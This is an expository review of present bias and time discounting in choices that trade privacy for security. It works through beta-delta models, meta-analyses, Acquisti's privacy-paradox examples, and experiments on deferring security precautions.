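# Present bias in decisions that trade privacy for security

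## Discounting, time inconsistency and what is given up with privacy

Present bias is the extra weight people give to what happens now, beyond a general preference for having good things sooner. Economists use it to explain why people save less than they mean to and put off unpleasant jobs. It may also help explain why people and governments accept measures that weaken privacy in return for protection from a threat. The protection seems to start at once, while much of any harm comes years later, often to someone else. It is hard to tell how much present bias explains, because ordinary impatience, doubt about the future and a preference for safety can each lead to the same decision.

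Suppose that a few weeks after a terrorist attack, a legislature is considering a bill that would let the state store a record of every call, message and internet connection in the country for two years. The records would show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Police who identified a suspect could look up that person's contacts from long before anyone had a reason to watch them. Legislators would benefit the same evening the bill passed, because they could tell frightened voters that they had acted. Police could search the records as soon as the system was running, but nobody in the legislature knows whether or when that would stop an attack.

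What people give up is privacy, which in this setting means control over who holds information about them and what the holders do with it. Some of that control goes on the day collection starts. The harms that follow from losing it are of several kinds:

- Misuse: an official looks up a former partner or a political rival, or a thief copies the whole store.
- Error: an analyst takes a shared phone for a link to a plot, and an innocent person has to explain it.
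- Discrimination: police search the records of one ethnic or religious group far more readily than anyone else's.
- Self-censorship: people who know that the state lists their calls stop ringing a journalist, a union or a psychiatrist.
- A shift of power towards whoever holds the data, which the next government inherits along with the servers.

These harms may arrive at different times. Self-censorship could begin within days of the vote, but misuse by a future government could begin only after that government is elected. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the bill brings a security gain worth 100 this year and a single privacy harm ten years from now, and that the legislature is one person who will feel both. These simplifications are all crude, especially the last.

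### Constant discounting and consistent plans

Economists usually compare a gain now with a harm later by means of a discount factor, delta (δ), a number between 0 and 1. They multiply the later payoff by δ once for every period of delay. If δ is 0.95 a year, a harm of 100 counts as 95 when it is one year off, as about 60 when it is ten years off and as 36 at twenty. The method is called exponential discounting, and it gives a stream of satisfactions u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on the present value

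U = u(0) + δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …

Paul Samuelson published the model in 1937 but had little faith that it described human behaviour. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) recounts that he was looking for a way to measure utility, the economist's word for satisfaction, and used choices over time to do so. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and thought it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of this kind. Economists still adopted the model almost at once. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), they treated it both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for public policy, for instance in cost-benefit analysis.

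The model always gives a payoff δ times the weight of an equal payoff due a year earlier, whether the earlier one is due tomorrow or in thirty years. A person who discounts this way never changes her ranking of two dated payoffs merely because time has passed.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) showed that when people discount by distance in time, only a constant discount factor for each period of delay keeps their plans consistent. Strotz imagined someone who plans the best use of a fixed stock of goods over some years, then stops partway to ask what would be best from there on. Every remaining date is now closer, so she weights each one differently. If each period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, the weights change in proportion and the old plan is still the best one. With any other pattern she will generally abandon it, even though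 she has learned nothing new and her circumstances are just as she expected. This is called time inconsistency. Strotz attributed it to caring more about an event, such as drinking champagne on 26 September, as the day gets nearer, and distinguished this from looking forward to the champagne because that date is one's birthday, which stays fixed in the calendar.

### Present bias and preference reversal

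Someone offered 100 now or 110 tomorrow may well take the 100. Offered 100 in a year or 110 in a year and a day, she may choose to wait the extra day. If she still prefers the immediate 100 when the year is up, she will have switched to the sooner option only because it is now close. Economists call this switch a preference reversal. Frederick and colleagues cite experiments that found the pattern in people and pigeons. Most such experiments ask both questions in one sitting and infer the later change of mind. Cheung (2024) points out in *Time Preference* that asking the same people again when the day comes is a more direct test, though a more expensive one.

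Exponential discounting cannot produce the reversal. To prefer 100 now to 110 tomorrow, a person needs a daily δ below 0.91, and the same δ would make her prefer 100 in a year to 110 a day later. It would also discount anything a year away to less than a trillionth of its value, which is hard to reconcile with people saving for retirement.

Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones, fits better than a constant discount rate. A simple version gives a payoff at delay t the weight 1/(1 + αt), where α sets how fast the weight falls. In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 immediately. Frederick and colleagues report median answers of $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

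The version most economists use is simpler still. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a paper of 1997, kept the exponential model and added a single extra markdown, beta (β), on everything that is not immediate:

U = u(0) + β[δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …]

or, more briefly, U = u(0) + β Σ δᵗu(t), with the sum running from t = 1. When β equals 1 this is exponential discounting again. When β is below 1 the chooser has present bias. Laibson took the formula from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had devised it in 1968 to study altruism between generations, a use rather close to the problem of privacy harms that fall on other people later.

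Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is so close to 1 over a single day that it can be ignored. A person choosing today prefers 100 now to 110 tomorrow, because β reduces the 110 to 88. If the choice is instead between 100 in a year and 110 a day later, β reduces both sums, to 80 and 88 (the year's ordinary discounting shrinks both alike), and the preference reverses. The figures have to represent satisfaction felt on the day, not cash, because someone who receives money this morning need not spend it this morning. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, gives this as a reason to doubt measurements of present bias that rely on small cash payments.

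The three kinds of discounting give a future harm quite different weights. In this illustration, δ is 0.95 a year, α is 0.25 and β is 0.7.

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Beta-delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 10 years | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The beta-delta chooser discounts the harm by a third for not being immediate, and then by only five percent for each further year. The hyperbolic chooser's yearly discount shrinks gradually. Some evidence supports the single drop. When Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no sign that discount rates keep falling with delay. They also report an alternative interpretation from Daniel Read, who asked people about a two-year interval and about the three eight-month intervals that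 compose it. People discounted each eight-month interval at about the same rate, but they discounted the two years as a whole less than the three intervals combined. Part of what looks like declining impatience may therefore come from how finely the question divides the time.

The bill discussed earlier brings a gain of 100 this year and a harm in ten years. A legislator with a δ of 0.95 and no present bias will vote for it as long as the harm is below about 167, since 167 × 0.60 is 100. If she also has a β of 0.7, the limit rises to about 239, and present bias accounts for the difference. O'Donoghue and Rabin state in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that, leaving ordinary discounting aside, a present-biased person will accept a delayed harm up to 1/β times as large as today's reward. They add that even a slight bias can do great damage in one decision if the stakes are large enough.

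Suppose the harm is 200. The present-biased legislator votes for the bill if it takes effect today. If the same bill would start a year from now, with its harm also a year later, β reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison and she votes against. If she votes again a year later on a bill that starts that day, she votes for it. This reversal is the sign of present bias, provided the threat is the same on both dates, which it seldom will be after a real attack. A legislator who supports the bill whichever start date it has may be impatient or may care a great deal about security, but her votes are no evidence of present bias. The same test works for a person deciding whether to give a company personal data for some immediate convenience.

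### Naive and sophisticated choosers

People may or may not foresee their own reversals. A naive chooser believes that she will be free of present bias from tomorrow, while a sophisticated chooser knows that she will have it every time. O'Donoghue and Rabin show how this matters with an example in which someone has a coupon for one film on one of the next four Saturdays. The films improve each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. There is no ordinary discounting, and β is one half.

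A person without present bias waits for the last film, worth 13. The naive chooser skips the first two films because he expects to wait for the last one, which is worth 6.5 to him even at half weight. In week three he prefers 8 now to 6.5, so he goes. The sophisticated chooser does worst. She knows she would give in during week three, so in week two she would compare 5 now with half of 8 and take the 5. She foresees that too, so in week one she compares 3 now with half of 5 and sees the worst film.

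Self-knowledge helps when the sacrifice comes before the reward. In a companion example, the same person has to miss one of the four films to write a report. If he is naive, he puts it off until he has to miss the best film, whereas a sophisticated chooser writes it in week two. A surveillance law resembles the coupon because the reward comes first. Repealing the law later is more like writing the report, since somebody has to take the political risk now for a gain in privacy spread over years, and a naive legislature can keep intending to do it next session.

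A sophisticated chooser can use a commitment device, a restriction on her own later choices that helps her keep to a plan. Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus asking to be bound fast, and tighter still if he begged for release. Laibson studies savings that people cannot get at quickly, such as pensions and houses. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let executive students at MIT choose their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. The students could have made all three due at the end of term, but many set earlier deadlines, which makes sense only if they distrusted their later selves, as a naive chooser would not.

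For a legislature, the nearest equivalent to binding oneself might be a law that lapses on a set date unless the members renew it. But Strotz thought people seldom bind themselves because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and they will give something up to keep their options open. Legislators who rule out a surveillance power in calm times also rule it out for an emergency in which using it might be right.

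### Impatience, present bias and doubt

The bill's supporters might be called short-sighted for three different reasons. A legislator with a low δ discounts the future at a constant rate, so she cares less about 2036 than about 2026 and will judge the trade-off the same way next year. A legislator with a β below 1 gives extra weight to the present over all later dates. A third legislator does not discount the future at all but doubts that the harm will ever happen.

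Frederick and colleagues separate uncertainty from impatience and present bias. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for simply preferring satisfaction sooner. Cheung distinguishes impatience from present bias. Differences in patience predict that some people will make more far-sighted choices than others, but not that anyone will give in to temptation or go back on a plan.

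Doubt about whether a payoff will arrive is the hardest of these to isolate, because only the present is certain. Reddinger illustrates this by interpreting δ as a chance of survival. A person with no impatience who faces a steady risk in each period of never getting the payoff (a constant hazard rate) will weight the future just as an exponential discounter does. Cheung warns experimenters that if people trust a payment handed over in the laboratory more than one promised for next month, their mistrust will show up in the results as present bias.

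A vote for the bill doesn't show whether a legislator is present-biased or thinks the harm may not occur. At ten years' distance, the present-biased legislator multiplied a harm of 200 by 0.42, got 84, and voted yes. A colleague with δ and β both equal to 1, who believes there is a 42 percent chance that the harm will occur, also gets 84 and votes yes. A commitment device might help the first legislator keep to the plan she would have made a year earlier, but it wouldn't help the second, whose vote should change only in response to evidence about how likely the harm is.

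## How people weigh a gain now against a loss later

The legislator's β of 0.7 was only an illustration. Economists have measured β many times, usually by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024) reviewed 100 papers that compared people's answers to such questions with their behaviour in real life, and 93 of them used only gains. Giving up privacy for security brings a gain now and a loss later. If people treat a later loss differently from a later reward, the usual estimates may be a poor guide to this choice.

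### The measured size of present bias

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles. In a convex time budget, participants divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, and the experimenter varies how much they earn by waiting. β averaged 0.98 to 0.99 for money, which is hardly any present bias. When participants divided tedious work instead, β averaged 0.88 to 0.91, so they left more of it for later than they would have chosen in advance.

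Researchers who expect to find present bias may not publish results that show none. After two corrections for this, the estimate for effort was still between 0.90 and 0.93, but a third raised it to 0.99, which is indistinguishable from no bias. These estimates come from only nine studies.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and found present bias. Its β for money is 0.94 after correction (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97), and its β for everything else is 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86). *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) covered 62 papers and found β values a good deal lower for both.

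| Meta-analysis | Money | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.91 (effort only) |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | 0.82, or 0.87 corrected | 0.66 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | 0.94 corrected | 0.75 (effort lies between this and money) |

We should expect less present bias with money, because people need not spend it on the day they receive it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue that time preferences don't affect choices between dated payments unless people are short of cash. Someone with savings can take $110 next month instead of $100 today and still go out to dinner tonight. Tedious work is a better test because it is unpleasant while people are doing it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, compared the two kinds of choice and found very little time inconsistency with money but considerably more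 with effort.

Even experiments that measure present bias with effort may understate it. Experimenters often ask many questions and then carry out one randomly chosen answer, so a participant who agrees to do a chore "now" may never have to do it. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain.

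### How long the present lasts

The beta-delta formula doesn't specify how long the present lasts, but it seems to be short. Imai and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. Among the money experiments they compared, β was lower, meaning more present bias, when participants got the "immediate" payment before the session ended than when they were only promised it by the end of the day.

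This could explain why many careful experiments with money find so little bias. Researchers want the early payment to be no easier to collect than the late one, and *How Soon is Now?*, which describes an experiment in Kenya, suggests that they often delayed the early payment slightly to achieve this. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a similar point about experiments that put off every payment on purpose. The delay removes any difference in trust or convenience, but also removes present bias. When people in these experiments discount at a constant rate, that is evidence for a single drop after the present and against a hyperbolic curve.

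If the present lasts only hours, a security gain that arrives a month after a vote is in the future, so β reduces the weight people give to both the gain and the harm.

### Losses and dread

People generally discount losses less than gains, a pattern known as the sign effect. Thaler reported it in 1981, and later experiments have found it too. For example, the same person may take $80 today over $100 in three months but choose to pay $85 today rather than $100 in three months, and no single discount rate fits both choices.

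Part of the reason may be that some people want any outcome, good or bad, settled at once, which makes an early gain more attractive and a late loss less attractive. Another reason is dread, the unpleasantness of waiting for something bad. Suppose a person with a δ of 0.95 a year faces a loss of 100 in a year. Discounting reduces it to 95, but if worry adds 1 for each month of waiting, the total is about 107, and she would rather take the loss of 100 today.

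Some people prefer to get a loss over with, even if it means losing more. Most experiments can't detect this because they never offer a choice between a larger loss now and a smaller one later. David Hardisty and Elke Weber offered that choice in a 2009 study, and 28.5 percent of participants showed negative discounting of a monetary loss, meaning they gave the later loss more weight than an equal one today.

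The sign effect and dread count against the idea that people ignore harms merely because they come later, but they don't show that people lack present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin list the pleasure or pain of anticipation among the things that researchers have confused with present bias or with evidence against it. A person can dread a loss for months and still put it off when the day comes, for example by cancelling a dental appointment. The effort experiments support this, since tedious work is a kind of loss and people postpone it. Unlike tedious work, payments don't hurt at a fixed moment, so asking people whether they would rather pay now or later has the same weakness as asking whether they would rather receive money now or later.

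Dread also depends on expecting the loss. Someone who gets a bill knows she will have to pay it, but a voter who doubts that anyone will ever misuse her phone records, or assumes it will happen to somebody else, has much less to dread.

### When the gain comes first

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing mixed intertemporal tradeoffs with pure gains or pure losses*, directly tested choices that pair a gain now with a loss later, first with 181 Chinese students and then with 815 people recruited online. Each participant answered 27 questions of one of four types: pure gains, pure losses, a loss followed by a gain, or a gain followed by a loss. A typical question of the last type was whether to accept 24 yuan now and pay 35 yuan in 29 days.

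People discounted the later outcome least when it was a loss that followed a gain. At the typical discount rates in the larger sample, a gain of 100 yuan due in 30 days counted as about 70 yuan now, or 84 if it followed a payment. A loss of 100 yuan after the same delay counted as 95, or 97 if it followed a gain.

The participants may seem remarkably patient because anyone who refused an expensive loan counted as patient. Ma and colleagues point out that people may refuse because they dislike debt, feel losses more strongly than gains or prefer to leave things as they are, none of which has much to do with time. Answers also depended on the order of the questions. In a preliminary test, 43 percent of one group agreed to receive 640 yuan now and pay back 780 in a year, but only 24.5 percent agreed in another group that saw the questions in reverse order.

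Mansell and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more people and left out the plain yes-or-no offer. They ran a pilot with 3,200 Americans and a main study with about 7,000 online participants, again giving each person one type of question. Everyone made 17 choices between an option today and one that included paying or receiving $100 in three months. To make a mixed question, they added $25 today to both options or subtracted it from both. For example, "pay $50 today or pay $100 in three months" became "pay $25 today, or receive $25 today and pay $100 in three months". This left the difference between the options unchanged, so someone who cared only about amounts and dates should have answered the same way.

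The table gives the main results. Each dollar figure is the sum today that participants treated as equal to $100 in three months, calculated from the average number of patient choices. The last column gives the average strength of the correlation between patience and 17 real-life behaviours, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Type of choice | Patient choices out of 17 | $100 in three months counts as | Average time taken | Correlation with behaviour |
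|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10.3 | $74 | 37 seconds | 0.10 |
| Loss now, gain later | 11.3 | $79 | 53 seconds | 0.08 |
| Loss | 13.7 | $91 | 42 seconds | 0.09 |
| Gain now, loss later | 13.5 | $90 | 70 seconds | 0.05 |

People gave the later loss about 90 percent of its full weight whether or not a gain came first, so the immediate gain did not make them disregard the loss. But a 10 percent discount over three months is still steep. At a constant rate, it would reach about a third in a year, and far more over the ten years in the surveillance bill example.

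Neither set of experiments can show how much of this is present bias. Every question included an outcome today, so the researchers could not look for preference reversals. The payments were also hypothetical, because it is hard to charge people for taking part in a study. That may matter less than it seems, since Cheung reports that recent meta-analyses found no difference between real and hypothetical rewards in impatience or present bias, but those findings come mainly from studies of gains.

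Mansell and colleagues had expected the mixed questions to predict real behaviour better, because behaviours such as smoking have the same structure, with pleasure now and illness later. In the pilot, the gain-now-loss-later questions were the best predictor of 11 out of 27 behaviours, more than any other type, but the average correlations were too close to tell the types apart. In the main study, these questions were the weakest predictors overall. Their correlation with a combined measure of smoking, drinking and drug use was 0.07, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary questions about gains. They predicted late credit card payments about as well as the gain questions did, with a correlation of 0.22, perhaps because a credit card bill is a payment that follows a gain.

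Ma and colleagues had no more success. In their second experiment, people who discounted losses more after a gain gambled more and were less likely to pay off their credit in full, as predicted. Contrary to the prediction, they were also more likely to floss and to be on a diet. Because the experiment covered 14 outcomes and four types of question, some of these links may be due to chance.

One explanation is that the mixed questions are harder and produce noisier answers. Nearly 20 percent of people who got the gain-now-loss-later version switched back and forth between the options inconsistently, compared with about 13 percent for gains. Another explanation is that discounting matters less to these behaviours than researchers assume. O'Donoghue and Rabin think differences in smoking have far more to do with taste, price and the friends someone had when young than with present bias. Someone's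 answers about $100 in three months are therefore weak evidence of how she would treat a risk to her privacy, which differs from a bill in more ways than smoking does.

### The difficulty of valuing a delayed payoff

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023) that the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money comes largely from mistakes. People find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth, and those who are unsure don't adjust their answers enough for the length of the delay. Their choices can therefore look like hyperbolic discounting even if their underlying preferences are exponential.

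Suppose again that someone's true δ is 0.95 a year, so that 100 is worth 95, 60 and 36 to her after one, ten and twenty years. She isn't sure of this, so she blends 70 percent of the true value with 30 percent of a safe, middling guess of 50. Her answers are then about 82, 57 and 40. She seems to discount the first year by 18 percent, but each year between the tenth and the twentieth by only about 3 percent. She therefore undervalues a harm a year away and slightly overvalues one twenty years away.

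Enke and his colleagues found that participants showed a more hyperbolic pattern if they were unsure of their answers or answered the same question differently when asked again. The pattern became stronger when the researchers made the questions harder. The most striking test removed the delay. Participants valued a sum that they would receive at once, after it had shrunk by a fixed percentage a given number of times. They had no reason to be impatient and could find the right answer by arithmetic, yet their answers followed almost the same hyperbolic curve.

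This is a serious problem for anyone who infers present bias from a curve fitted to choices between sums of money at different delays, but less so for the effort experiments. When someone divides work between two dates in advance, and then again on the first of those dates, the interval between the dates is the same both times. If she misjudges it, she should do so in much the same way each time. She has no obvious reason to move work to the later date when the earlier one arrives, unless she is present-biased or has learned something new about the work.

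Difficulty may make people more short-sighted in what they do, as well as in how they answer questions. In a model by Gabaix and Laibson, people discount the future more when they are under mental strain, and are more patient when they can forecast more accurately. On this view, the same person might weigh a later harm carefully in a quiet week and hardly at all in a crisis, even though her underlying preferences haven't changed.

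Uncertainty probably doesn't explain why people looked so patient about the later loss. Participants took nearly twice as long to answer the questions about a gain now and a loss later as the questions about gains, so mistakes caused by uncertainty ought to be common in them. But if uncertainty draws answers towards the middle of the list, it should have brought the average down to eight or nine patient choices out of 17, and the actual average was 13.5.

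## Present bias in individual privacy choices

A debt of $100 has a known size and date, but nobody can say what it will cost to have given a shop one's address, or when. Researchers have nonetheless used present bias to explain why people who say they value privacy do little to protect it, a mismatch they call the privacy paradox. The first to set this out as a formal model was Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*. He wanted to make sense of an experiment in which self-described privacy advocates revealed personal information for small rewards. (The explanation is disputed: Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, puts such behaviour down to uncertainty.)

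### A resolution that fails on the day

Suppose someone answers a survey question about whether she would encrypt her email to keep strangers from reading it. Setting up the encryption will take a tedious afternoon, a burden of C. Without it, she expects a harm of H, which would come n periods after that afternoon. H is weighted by how likely she thinks the harm is, so if she sees a one in ten chance of a harm of 1,000, H is 100.

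When she answers the survey, the afternoon and the harm both lie in the future, so β doesn't affect the comparison, and neither does the wait until the afternoon. She says she will protect herself if

C < δⁿH

When the afternoon comes, C is immediate and gets its full weight, while β still reduces the harm. She now decides against it if

C > βδⁿH

Both inequalities can hold for the same person. If δ is 1, H is 100 and β is one half, she will promise to protect herself at any cost between 50 and 100, then refuse when the time comes. She still thinks the risk is as large as she did before, and she answered the survey honestly.

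The number of resolutions that fail this way depends on β. At 0.9, which is typical of the experiments with tedious work, she abandons only those that cost between 90 and 100, which were hardly worth making. But β averaged 0.28 when the workers in Reddinger's experiment knew that their choices would take effect, and 0.90 otherwise. At 0.28, she would abandon any resolution that cost more than 28. Setting up encryption is certain to take up the afternoon, so the lower figure may be the better guide, though it comes from a single experiment.

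### The loyalty card

In Acquisti's first worked example, the gain comes before the cost. A supermarket gives a shopper a discount worth 2 when she joins its loyalty scheme, then uses what it learns about her to charge her 1 more in every later period through period 4. She can join in period 1, 2 or 3. If she joins in period 1, she gains 2 but later pays 3, a net loss of 1. A shopper without present bias waits until period 3, when she gains 2 and later pays only 1.

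Let β be one half and δ be 1. The three later charges count as 1.5, so joining at once looks worth 0.5 to the shopper. Waiting until period 3 also looks worth 0.5, because the net gain of 1 is halved. On these numbers she is indifferent between the two, although Acquisti has her join at once and end up worse off.

A sophisticated shopper has a stronger reason to join. She knows that if she waits, she will give in during period 2, when the discount is immediate and the two remaining charges get half weight. She would then gain 2 and lose 2, so she joins now for an apparent gain of 0.5. As with the film coupon, foreseeing her weakness makes her give in sooner.

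With a β of 0.9, joining immediately would look like a loss of 0.7, so the shopper would wait, as someone without present bias would. The example therefore shows how present bias could lead to a bad bargain, but not how often real shoppers make one.

### Putting off protection

In the second example, the cost comes first. Someone can buy a tool that protects her personal information, and both the tool's price and the danger of going without it rise over time. As more of her data gets out, protecting her becomes harder and intrusions do more damage.

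| Period | Cost of protecting herself now | Expected harm next period if she doesn't | The same harm at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 7.5 |

A person without present bias pays 5 immediately for the tool to avoid a later harm of 7. A naive person with a β of one half weighs that harm as only 3.5, so she puts off buying the tool until the next period. She then compares 6 with 4.5 and waits again, and finally compares 8 with 7.5. She never buys the tool and faces the largest harm.

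The sophisticated person has the same β but works backwards. She foresees that she would refuse the 8 in period 3, so waiting in period 2 would leave her facing the 15. In period 2 that 15 counts as 7.5, which is more than 6, so she will accept the 6. In period 1 she therefore compares 5 now with half of 6, which is 3, and waits until period 2.

All three people know every figure in the table, including how fast the danger is growing. The naive one is wrong only about what she will do later. Acquisti thought that real people also lack information, struggle to process what they have and are too optimistic, but he left these problems out of the examples to show that present bias alone could keep people from protecting themselves. If he is right, telling people more about the risks will not be enough to protect them.

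However, the sophisticated person's comparison leaves out the risk she runs while she waits. If she adds the 7 she risks by waiting to the 6 she will then pay, the total is 13, or 6.5 at half weight. That is more than 5, so she should buy the tool at once.

The argument still holds when each delay does little harm. Suppose that setting up a password manager causes someone 5 units of irritation whenever she does it, and that each week without one adds 0.5 units of expected harm. She is naive and has a β of 0.9. Doing the job today carries a burden of 5 units, while doing it next week seems to carry 0.9 × 5.5, or 4.95, so she waits. Next week she faces the same comparison. After a year she has accumulated 26 units of expected harm to avoid 5 units of irritation. A sophisticated person with the same β would wait a week at most, because a two-week delay would seem to carry a burden of 0.9 × 6,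 or 5.4 units.

A mild bias can thus do a lot of damage if people don't anticipate it, though they seem to anticipate part of it. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimated β for tedious work at 0.70 to 0.79, while participants' forecasts of their own choices implied 0.80 to 0.88.

### Being asked for consent

Privacy law in Europe and elsewhere relies heavily on asking people for consent, on the assumption that they will weigh the later harms properly. Abrardi, Cambini and Hoernig (2024), in *“I don't care about cookies!” data disclosure and time-inconsistent users*, modelled what happens if they don't. In the model, a user who uses an online service by an amount x, between 0 and 1, gets an immediate benefit of x(2 − x). Later she suffers a loss of privacy from whatever data the firm has passed on.

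Suppose the firm passes on everything and each unit of use has a later privacy cost of 1. A user without present bias stops at x = 0.5, where her gain after the privacy cost is 0.25. With β = 0.5, she continues to x = 0.75, and her gain falls to 0.19.

A consent form lets a user limit what data a firm passes on, but going through the settings is a nuisance now and the benefit comes later. If the form is tedious enough, she accepts everything and then tries to compensate by using the service less. A firm that earns money from her use has a reason to limit disclosure itself, to avoid putting her off. She may therefore be better off without the form.

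Abrardi and colleagues also looked at voluntary time limits, such as those Facebook and Apple offer. A sophisticated user can treat the limit as a commitment device. Because she expects to use the service less, she worries less about privacy and may let the firm share more of her data. The model assumes time inconsistency, so it is not evidence that users have it.

### When people expect the harm

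Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) surveyed 119 people online for *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making*. They recruited participants in May 2004 from a list of people interested in economic studies at Carnegie Mellon University, and described the subject as e-commerce to avoid attracting privacy enthusiasts. The average age was 24. About 89 percent said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Among those most concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address, 87.5 percent had given a supermarket their real details to get a loyalty card.

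The privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but give up personal information anyway, doesn't by itself show present bias. A person can dislike giving out her address and still think the discounts are worth it, both this year and next.

The survey did test for time inconsistency, using questions unrelated to privacy. 'Inconsistent' answers came from 44.0 percent of participants and consistent answers from 39.6 percent, while the rest fitted neither group. Acquisti and Grossklags reported no comparison of how the two groups handled their personal data. The result makes it plausible that many participants had present bias, but does not connect that bias to their loyalty cards.

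A comparison of protections against immediate and delayed harms is more suggestive. Some 54 percent had put their number on a do-not-call list and 52 percent regularly screened their calls, but only 18 percent had ever placed an alert on their credit report, which guards against identity theft. Telemarketing is an immediate nuisance, whereas identity theft may be years away. Ignorance explains part of the gap, since about a third of those without an alert didn't know they could have one. Excluding them raises the share with an alert only to about a quarter. Some people without an alert even overestimated the risk of identity theft.

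But nuisance calls are also much more likely than identity theft. Acquisti and Grossklags had already pointed out in *Losses, Gains, and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2003) that the burdens of protection are more certain, as well as more immediate, than the losses it prevents. Someone without present bias who thought identity theft unlikely would make the same choices.

In *It's now or never!*, Lünich, Marcinkowski and Kieslich (2021) surveyed 1,114 German internet users in December 2017, asking when they expected the benefits and harms to arrive. They randomly assigned each participant to questions about online shopping, online political participation or self-tracking (recording one's own health and exercise). Participants rated the timing of the benefits and of the harms on a scale from 1 (today) to 7 (the distant future), and the researchers counted "never" as 8.

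| Activity | Average timing of benefits | Average timing of harms | Expected both at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 3.5 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Political participation | 4.5 | 5.0 | 36% |
| Self-tracking | 4.6 | 4.8 | 34% |

People expected the benefits of shopping to come well before the harms. The gap was smaller for political participation, and for self-tracking it was small enough that it could be due to chance. In all three groups, people who expected the harm to come later also expected less of it.

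Lünich and colleagues interpret this as a sign of present bias, but the survey measured only expectations and didn't test for preference reversals. A person with time-consistent preferences can also believe that harms come later, and can care less about them for that reason if her δ is below 1. Counting "never" as a very late date also confuses doubting that a harm will happen with expecting it to happen late, although the results were generally similar without those answers.

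The figures on actual use fit poorly with any theory in which people weigh a gain against a discounted harm. Participants who expected larger benefits used the services more, but those who expected larger harms used them no less. Timing was weakly related to shopping, with people who expected the harm later buying more of their goods online. But the causation could run the other way, because years of shopping online without trouble may have persuaded people that any harm is far off.

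Other work also does not clearly separate present bias from ordinary impatience. Hallam and Zanella (2017), in *Online self-disclosure*, explain what people reveal on social networks as a balance of rewards and concerns that depends on how they discount the future. Ordinary impatience would also tip that balance towards disclosure. *The Paradox of Private Information Disclosure* describes three studies, including one of students and one of owners of wearable devices, that relate disclosure to a person's general outlook on time. A person may focus on the present consistently over time, so this outlook does not necessarily indicate present bias.

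In *An Empirical Investigation of The Effects of Discounting on Privacy Related Decisions*, Hornsby (2007) asked people to trade immediate protection against the long-term costs of losing control of their information. Their answers were compatible with hyperbolic discounting. This is weak evidence, particularly because people who find a delayed payment hard to value can produce the same curve by mistake, and a future loss of privacy must be harder to value than a payment. Hornsby also found no relationship between how people discounted privacy and how they discounted other things. If that is right, estimates of β from money or tedious work may not apply to privacy at all.

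### Agreeing to do it later

*A Promise Is A Promise* (Frik, Malkin and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who refuse to take computer security precautions now will agree to take them later, as Acquisti's two inequalities predict.

They first asked 300 people to imagine a message telling them to turn on automatic updates. One group could only accept or ignore it. A second group could also have the updates turned on in a week, and a third could ask for a reminder in a week. Among people who didn't already have automatic updates, 91 percent of the first group would ignore the message. In the second group 79 percent would ignore it and 12.5 percent chose to have the updates turned on in a week. Half of the third group chose the reminder.

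The second experiment had 734 participants, who could choose when to do the task or be reminded of it. It covered security updates, automatic backups and two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The table shows the percentage who chose "Don't ask me again" for two of these.

| Message and computer | Now or never | Could also pick a time | Could also ask for a reminder |
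|---|---|---|---|
| Update, Windows | 81 | 57 | 39 |
| Update, Mac | 60 | 34 | 15 |
| Two-step verification, Windows | 70 | 29 | 33 |
| Two-step verification, Mac | 64 | 58 | 34 |

Picking a time made no reliable difference for two-step verification on a Mac, or for backups on either kind of computer. The extra choices also led some people to put off what they would otherwise have done at once. In the first experiment, among those who already used automatic updates, the share who would turn them on immediately fell from 71 to 55 percent when they could set a date instead.

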